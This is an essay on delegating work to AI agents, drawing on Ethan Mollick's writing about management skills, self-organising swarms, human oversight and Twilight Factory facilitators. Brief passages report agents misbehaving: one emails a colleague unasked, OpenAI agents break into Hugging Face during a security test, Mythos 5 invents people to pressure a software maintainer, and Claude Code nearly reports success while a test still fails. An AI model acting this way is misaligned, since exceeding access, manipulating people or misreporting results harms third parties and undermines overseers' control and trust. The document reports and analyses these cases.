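The last term uses *R* − *H* because the person repairs a missed failure instead of redoing the task straight away. With *H* at 7 hours, *p* at 0.72 and *A* at 1 hour, the saving falls from about 4.0 hours to 1.3 hours. With *A* at 2 hours, it falls from 3.0 hours to about 16 minutes.

With these invented figures, halving the share of missed failures would save about 1.4 hours per task, so up to that much extra checking would be worth the time. In a chart caption preserved in *Thriving in a world of agentic AI*, a copy of his post, Mollick wrote that the hardest cases are "plausible-looking failures".

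### The case for management skills

Mollick says that people can make delegation worthwhile more often by giving better instructions and feedback and by making the results easier to evaluate. He argues that these are ordinary management skills. The idea predates the January post. In a November 2025 passage that Willison quoted, Mollick wrote that the "human in the loop" was changing from someone who fixes AI mistakes to someone who directs AI work.

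His main example was a class at the University of Pennsylvania in which students had four days to create a startup. Most were in the executive MBA programme and also worked as doctors, managers or company leaders. Few had ever written code. They built prototypes with Claude Code and Google's Antigravity, and used chatbots for market research, financial models and pitches. Mollick estimated that they got ten times further towards a real startup than earlier students had in a semester. Most of the prototypes had a working core feature, though only a couple were fully operational products. Students could also change direction easily by telling the AI what they now wanted.

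Mollick has taught entrepreneurship for a decade and a half, so he is well placed to notice a change this large. But the class had no control group, and he relied on his own experience to compare it with earlier classes. The students had new tools as well as management experience, so we can't tell from their success how much the management experience contributed. A better test would give the same tools and four days to people who had never managed anyone.

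Building a prototype is also only part of starting a business. A reader of One Useful Thing replied that the ideas seemed generic and that the big barrier for such businesses was the cost of marketing, not speed. Another asked how many of these businesses anyone could defend if someone else could build the same thing in four days.

The instructions Mollick recommends resemble documents that many professions already use, such as software requirements, film directors' shot lists and the US Marines' five-paragraph orders. He says that a good delegation document answers these questions:

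- What is the goal, and why does it matter?
- How far does the agent's authority extend?
- What does finished work look like?
- Which outputs does the person need, including interim ones for following progress?
- What should the agent check before it reports that it has finished?

The last two questions make the result easier to check and more likely to be right. Such a document matters less when the person has nothing specific in mind. Mollick got a complete 1980s-style adventure game from a one-paragraph prompt, but he would have been happy with any good game.

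One reader objected that they often rethink an idea when explaining it to someone, and always do when evaluating the results. If so, part of *A* is useful work that the person would otherwise have to do at another time, and the rule undervalues delegation.

### Expertise and profession

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence on what people contribute when they work with agents. It analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans.

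A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a script had to enforce. By the strictest measure, which requires evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the higher-rated users in 91% to 92%. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts, compared with 5 for novices.

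Profession mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached the strict standard 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group.

Mollick concluded in mid-2026 that expertise mattered and profession didn't, and that the best way to use agents was to think of yourself as a manager. The study supports the first conclusion better than the second. Managers had the highest strict success rate, slightly above software engineers. But Anthropic warns that managers may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for, and saying so counts as evidence of success.

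The link between expertise and success may be inflated too, because a model judged both from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session full of misunderstandings could lower both ratings, even if the user knew the subject well. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, but that doesn't remove this problem.

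Still, the pattern fits the rule, because people who know a subject can ask more precisely and spot errors sooner, which raises *p* and lowers *A*. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit.

### Agents that organise themselves

In *The Dot and the Swarm* (1 October 2026), Mollick wrote that he had got "something fairly large wrong". He had expected people would have to design how agents work together, much as they design a company, and that learning to do it would take time. Instead, agents had learned to organise themselves.

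Mollick called this an instance of the Bitter Lesson, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. He had seen the same thing happen with prompting, where people wrote elaborate step-by-step templates until newer models planned the steps better themselves. He teaches managers, and he admitted he had believed management would be different.

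Others had predicted this. On the day the January post appeared, a reader cited the Bitter Lesson against it and said the AI could interview the user, write the delegation document and do the first review. In April, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) proposed in *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis* that the next leap in AI would come from models that break down tasks and manage themselves.

A mathematical result changed Mollick's mind. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It had used a swarm of thousands of agents that divided up work and exchanged messages largely by themselves, sending about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. OpenAI's staff split the agents into a few groups working on different problems and later moved the effort to Navier–Stokes, while Codex passed the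 best ideas between groups. Mollick pointed out that no human manager could have decided which of those messages mattered.

In his own, much smaller example, he asked Codex to brainstorm ideas for a post, and it started three agents. When he described three teams (brainstormers, researchers and a panel of readers) in a few sentences, it started thirteen. In *30 Months on the Exponential*, he described giving an "orchestrator" agent a couple of sentences about the charts he wanted. It assigned the research and design to other agents, and he chose among the versions they produced.

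In both examples the person no longer had to plan in detail how the agents were organised, but still chose the goal and judged the results. When agents organise themselves, the person spends less time on the asking part of *A*, but not necessarily less time checking. If checking still takes 109 minutes for a 404-minute task, the break-even success rate stays at 27% however little time the person spends asking.

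The Navier–Stokes problem also suited a swarm unusually well because the goal was precise and mathematicians can check a proof against fixed rules, whereas there is no equivalent test for a marketing plan.

Agents are beginning to find some of the goals too. One of Mollick's personal agents found a wrong project number in his email about a town permit and drafted a correction. Meta's agent, Muse, found that an airline credit was about to expire. These small tasks served aims he already had, so they don't show that agents can decide what a company should attempt.

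Evidence also suggests that designing the organisation by hand still helps. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, used ideas from research on human management to build a system for proving theorems. On 23 hard problems, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% with independent agents, 57% with a team of four, and 78% with their phased organisation. Agents in a simple group tend to stick to one line of reasoning, so the system deliberately explores alternatives. It also has a team check each promising answer. In other experiments, the same ten agents scored up to 13 points higher with the better team structure, which varied by task.

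These results show that Mollick's "Nope" to his old view was too sweeping for late 2026, but they don't refute the Bitter Lesson. Sutton claimed that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term and then falls behind. The test here is whether the advantage of hand-designed teams shrinks with each new model. Lattimer and colleagues also note that agents built on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes. A swarm that reviews its own work may therefore miss errors that a person would catch.

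In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Breunig (2025) had raised a different objection a year earlier. He was replying to Mollick's essay arguing that organisations might train agents on examples of good output without understanding their own processes, if they could define quality. Breunig answered that most organisations he had encountered struggled to define their objectives, and that people game the measures these organisations do adopt. Sutton's examples of the bitter lesson came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, where success is easy to measure. Breunig also argued that computation costs money, so a small specialised system can be the better choice even when a general one works.

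Breunig's point about objectives still applies after Mollick's reversal, because people still have to set the objectives for self-organising agents. A swarm with a vague goal can divide up the work efficiently and still produce something nobody wanted. His point about cost has weakened as AI has become cheaper, though thousands of agents still cost far more than one.

*Human-Pilled* (O'Reilly, 2026) accepts the Bitter Lesson but argues that human expertise gives a model focus. A manager at O'Reilly's company, O'Reilly Media, wanted to hire another engineer, and an agent that studied the department's work agreed. When the technology chief told the agent to consult the company's collection of expert knowledge, it concluded that another hire would make things worse and recommended finding out why the team had so much repetitive work. O'Reilly sells access to that collection, and his account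 doesn't establish which recommendation was right. But the example shows that knowing which experts to consult can change an agent's answer, even when much of their knowledge is already in the model.

Mollick's admission also covers only how agents work with one another. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, published two months later, he wrote that agents still have a very limited view of what people are for. When they need something, they go back to whoever started the task rather than to the right person.

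## What human oversight becomes when work is delegated

When Mollick complains that agents turn to the wrong people, he assumes that people still have a role after they delegate work. In 2024 that role was mostly catching errors. Wally Boston's *Co-Intelligence* quotes the first book's advice that the human in the loop must be able to "check the AI for hallucinations and lies".

By November 2025 Mollick thought that the "human who fixes AI mistakes" was becoming the "human who directs AI work". In *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3*, published on One Useful Thing, he describes asking an agent to find the predictions in his old posts and check which had come true. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3, read the files and gave him a plan, and he changed a few details. It then did the research, built a website and tested it in his browser. He still had to correct some misjudgments, but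 he felt in control because the agent checked in with him and he could see its work. Many of the agents he has used since then checked in much less and showed him much less of their work.

### Judging work that nobody watched

Two months before the Gemini trial, Mollick compared the newest models to wizards, because they turned vague requests into impressive work through steps he couldn't see. In One Useful Thing's *On Working with Wizards*, he described giving OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro his first major academic paper and asking it to criticise the methods and apply better ones. In under ten minutes it returned a detailed critique. It found a small error, involving numbers in two related tables, that no reviewer had noticed. Mollick could confirm the error by looking at the tables, but not that the model had run the statistical experiments it described.

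Mollick recommended "provisional trust", which means asking whether a result is useful enough for its purpose instead of whether it is completely correct. He acknowledged that this approach can miss errors. A driver with bad GPS directions soon reaches a dead end, but a wrong figure in a polished spreadsheet can go unnoticed, and better AI makes such errors harder to find. Provisional trust therefore depends on knowing how much harm a hidden mistake could do, and people are worst at judging that in fields they don't know.

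A reader of One Useful Thing replied that this opacity is a design choice. The reader watched Claude Code's reasoning as it worked and often caught it about to report success when a test was still failing. Mollick's experience with Gemini 3 supports this view, since he felt in control of an agent whose developers had let him see its work.

By June 2026, though, showing people an AI's steps would have done less to help them oversee it, because there could be too many to read. Mollick asked Anthropic's new model, Fable, for a map of how far a person can travel from various cities in a given time. Fable started other agents, collected data on more than 2,200 flights along with rail schedules and road speeds, and made hundreds of small decisions without consulting him. It didn't show him the details, and he thought the process would have been too long to be worth following anyway. Mollick acknowledged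 that better ways to watch and steer these models might arrive, but he suspected that more capable models would leave people with less to do.

Mollick could still judge the map itself. He noticed that travel times to remote places such as Greenland were only estimates, and asked Fable to find real ones. He wrote that he was no longer the wizard but a patron, who describes what he wants, pays for it and judges the result.

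### The conjurer

In October 2026 Mollick called someone who works this way a conjurer, who summons agents when needed, assigns them work and evaluates the results. He added the conjurer to the centaur and cyborg of his first book because both of those keep the person in the loop, and "you can only be in so many loops at once". He called this approach the most powerful way to use AI, but warned that people lose control over how the AI gets its results.

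In June he had denied that this was a loss of control "in the obvious sense", because Fable followed instructions remarkably well. The two statements are compatible. Conjurers control the request and can reject the result, but they give up the choices in between. It helps to separate four things that people may mean by oversight:

| What the person does | What delegation changes |
|---|---|
| Chooses the goal | Very little, though a vague goal leaves more for the agent to decide |
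| Approves actions | The person loses this unless the agent has to stop and ask |
| Follows the process | The person loses most of this, because the steps are hidden or too numerous |
| Checks the result | This matters more, and gets harder as the work becomes more sophisticated |

Checking the result can't replace the other three. Mathematicians can check the Navier–Stokes proof without knowing how OpenAI's swarm found it. But Davenport (2026) points out in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had used data from a human researcher who was close to a solution. Even if the proof is flawless, only a record of the process can answer that question. Checking a finished report also doesn't undo an email that the agent sent while working on it.

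### Dark and Twilight Factories

StrongDM, a security software company, has gone further than most in removing people from software development. Under the rules of its Software Factory, no human writes or reviews the code. People still decide what to build. 4o4-ai's *the shape of the thing*, a summary of Mollick's account, says a three-person team announced the system, which works from product roadmaps that people write. Testing agents try out the software in a simulated customer environment that they build themselves. The company expects to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer.

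Mollick calls this a dark factory, a place where machines do so much of the work that the owner could turn off the lights. StrongDM's staff choose the goal and leave most of the checking to agents, which is reasonable only if the tests are good. If the coding and testing agents make the same mistake about what customers do, the software will pass the tests and still fail its users.

In August 2026 Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that dark factories can make sense for software, which has relatively clear tests, but that most organisations should not aim to minimise human involvement. He and Lilach Mollick proposed the Twilight Factory instead, in which agents still do most of the work but seek out people at certain points. An orchestrator agent runs the work, and a separate facilitator agent decides when to bring people in. The Mollicks give the facilitator four reasons to involve someone.

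The first is approval. Agents should not spend money, contact outsiders or open sensitive material without it. When Mollick asked two agents to help with a task, one of them emailed a colleague of his. He blamed himself, because he had earlier given it permission to send email. In July 2026, during a security test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a public site for AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not set up any of them to ask a person for anything. Mollick suspects that agents that never ask are becoming the default elsewhere too, because full automation is the easy option.

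Delegated work also needs expert oversight because AI still lags far behind experts on parts of their work. After Fable built a piece of research software, Mollick used his knowledge of the field to find errors and omissions, some of which came from the design he had asked for. A facilitator could have asked him about doubtful choices while the agents were still building the software.

The Mollicks also want agents to ask people for ideas in order to get more variety. Mollick and five colleagues found that AI produced more commercially viable ideas than groups of people did, but that the AI's ideas were very similar to one another. A company planning its strategy would therefore want ideas from its staff before the agents settled on a direction. Better prompting made the AI's ideas almost as varied as people's, so this reason for asking people may weaken, though people still had kinds of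 ideas that the AI did not.

Finally, a facilitator should involve people when a decision is interesting. Mollick borrows this idea from the game designer Sid Meier, who described games as a series of interesting decisions. If agents take all of those and leave people with approvals and failures, Mollick writes, "we will have automated the wrong half of the job". His travel map came close to this. Fable suggested copying the style of an 1881 map of journeys from London, and Mollick only approved it, though the design was arguably the most enjoyable choice in the project.

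### How many agents a person can oversee

Tom Davenport, a management scholar who co-wrote an early book on agents, thinks that a human in the loop can work only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He argues that nobody can keep track of what a larger group is doing, and that large swarms should be illegal. He notes that Google DeepMind researchers hope agents will monitor one another but admit that nobody yet knows how to make this work.

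Davenport doesn't derive the figure of ten, but simple arithmetic shows where such a limit could come from. If each agent needs one human decision an hour and each decision takes six minutes, one person can serve ten agents. At that rate, a swarm of 10,000 would need 1,000 people.

A facilitator raises the limit by passing on only the decisions that need a person. Suppose that 1% of the swarm's 10,000 decisions an hour need a person, and that the facilitator correctly flags 95% of those. If it raised no false alarms, it would pass on 95 decisions an hour, which about ten people could handle. It would also miss five an hour, or 440 over the 88 hours that OpenAI's mathematics swarm ran. These figures are invented, but they show the tradeoff in the Twilight Factory, which makes large groups of agents manageable by relying on another agent to identify when a person should step in.

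There are good reasons to doubt that agents can do this well yet. The AI teammate in the Google study that Mollick described often went to the wrong people. One reader of his August post suggested giving agents ethical guidelines and telling them to contact a supervisor whenever they might be breaking one. That would help, but only when the agent recognises the problem.

The best answer to the approval problem is to take the decision away from the facilitator. An agent with no access to email, payments or confidential files can't misuse them, however badly it judges the situation. Fixed permissions also answer part of Davenport's case, because the danger depends on what agents can access as well as how many there are. Ten thousand agents in a properly closed system can do less harm than one with a company's bank login. A limit on the number of agents would also have ruled out the Navier–Stokes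 swarm.

Strict permissions create a stream of requests that people may start approving without reading, while loose ones make the facilitator's judgment matter again. The person who approves can also be misled. In a stress test that Mollick describes, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access, and the model invented people to press a software maintainer into accepting its code. No permission setting can make an agent ask for expertise, fresh ideas or help with an interesting choice. Those requests depend entirely on the facilitator's judgment, though mistakes there are usually less dangerous.

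In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Hugging Face researchers Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank AI systems by how much control the user gives up and argue that the risks to people rise with each step. They accept that less autonomous agents can be useful if people keep meaningful control. Mollick agrees that users give up control but thinks the results often justify it.

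The Twilight Factory meets their objection only if people set the limits on what agents may do and can stop the work without waiting for an agent to ask. The design looks like a compromise they could accept, since people keep authority over risky actions, but the facilitator decides when to consult people and therefore when people get control back.

### Who keeps the judgment to check

A reader of One Useful Thing thought Mollick expected too much kindness from managers. The reader wrote that companies have no motive to preserve the enjoyable parts of a job if doing so makes automation less efficient, and that they already pay teachers and journalists less because those workers love their work.

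Mollick told Axios that most chief executives he talks to don't want pure automation, because a company doesn't gain a competitive advantage by firing everyone and replacing them with AI (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). His August post makes a more practical argument against pure automation, that people who never make the interesting choices don't develop the judgment they will need later.

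The second answer is stronger, but it may not persuade a company. Automation brings savings immediately, while the benefit of training an employee well comes years later and may go to their next employer. Mollick told Mills that governments should encourage companies to use AI to augment work rather than automate it, which suggests that companies can't be relied on to do so themselves.

Delegation could also undermine the checking that it relies on. In *On Working with Wizards*, Mollick wrote that each task people hand over takes away a chance to build the expertise they need to evaluate the result. He asked how anyone could learn to verify work in a field they hadn't mastered when AI kept them from mastering it, but he had no solution. The problem is worst for beginners, since a novice who delegates everything may never gain the working knowledge that helped users in Anthropic's study of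 Claude Code.

Experienced people can also lose chances to learn when they delegate work. Loren Stewart, an engineer at the media company Every, built a "code factory" that splits his plans into pieces for agents to work on in parallel. According to the editor's introduction to *What Karl Marx Would Say About My Coding Agents* (Stewart, 2026), when he handed off the coding he also lost the trial and error that had taught him and made the work satisfying. One engineer's experience doesn't measure any loss of skill, but it suggests that interesting work and expertise can disappear together.

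One remedy is to keep the part of a task that teaches you the most. Lydia Arnold, an educator who applied Mollick's three categories to her own work, delegates the weekly digesting of circulars but would never hand over the first reading and coding (labelling by theme) of interview-style data. Arnold (2026), in *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice*, explains that she needs to know the data herself. She is more willing to use AI later to refine the codes, when she can tell whether its suggestions fit. This method takes time, and a beginner would need a teacher or manager to point out which part of the work teaches the most.

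### Does the October reversal undo the August design?

Mollick made his October admission about self-organising agents a month after proposing the Twilight Factory. The facilitator depends on careful human design, so the Bitter Lesson may apply to it too. In 2025, Gemini 3 could already determine when to ask for his approval without a separate agent. Newer models may learn to do this well enough to make the facilitator unnecessary.

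That would change how agents involve people, but they would still need to involve them. Mollick knew in August that agents could organise themselves, and his proposal started from the question of what people should do in that case. Agents can get better at dividing up work, but even one that plans better than any manager can't spend a company's money unless its owners grant that authority. The owners remain responsible for how it is used.

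Some of the other reasons for involving people are less likely to last. Better models will need human expertise less often, and they may produce more varied ideas. Leaving interesting decisions to people will still be worthwhile however good agents become, because the purpose is to benefit the person. But training an agent only to finish tasks doesn't reward it for doing this, which may be why agents learned to coordinate with one another before they learned whom to ask for help. Somebody has to decide that keeping people involved is worth the delay, and build that into the agents' goals.

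### Doom and immediate risks

Mollick has long thought that catastrophe takes up too much of the discussion about AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence* reports that, around the time of his first book, he considered an existential threat unlikely but included it among four possible futures because enough serious people worried about it. In July 2025 he told WBUR (2025) that public conversation paid too little attention to making the technology work for people. Mollick (2026) made a similar point in *The Overhang* that September, saying that focusing only on worries about future AI ignored how much AI could already do, though he didn't think the people who had those worries were wrong.

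In his Axios interview, published on 2 November 2026, Mollick told Mills that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from about a thousand other problems, including the effect on jobs and the damage to schools. The loss of expertise and interesting work is another such problem, since it could happen even if every agent did exactly what its user asked.

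The approval problem is harder to classify. An unwanted email to a colleague is a nuisance, but the same lack of a check could let a more capable agent with wider access do serious damage. Mollick accepts this. In August he wrote that recent incidents had shown that AI's cybersecurity and control risks were more than hypothetical, before turning to what they meant for people at work. Davenport's case against swarms is also based on break-ins that have already happened, so it concerns the immediate risks that Mollick wants people to discuss.
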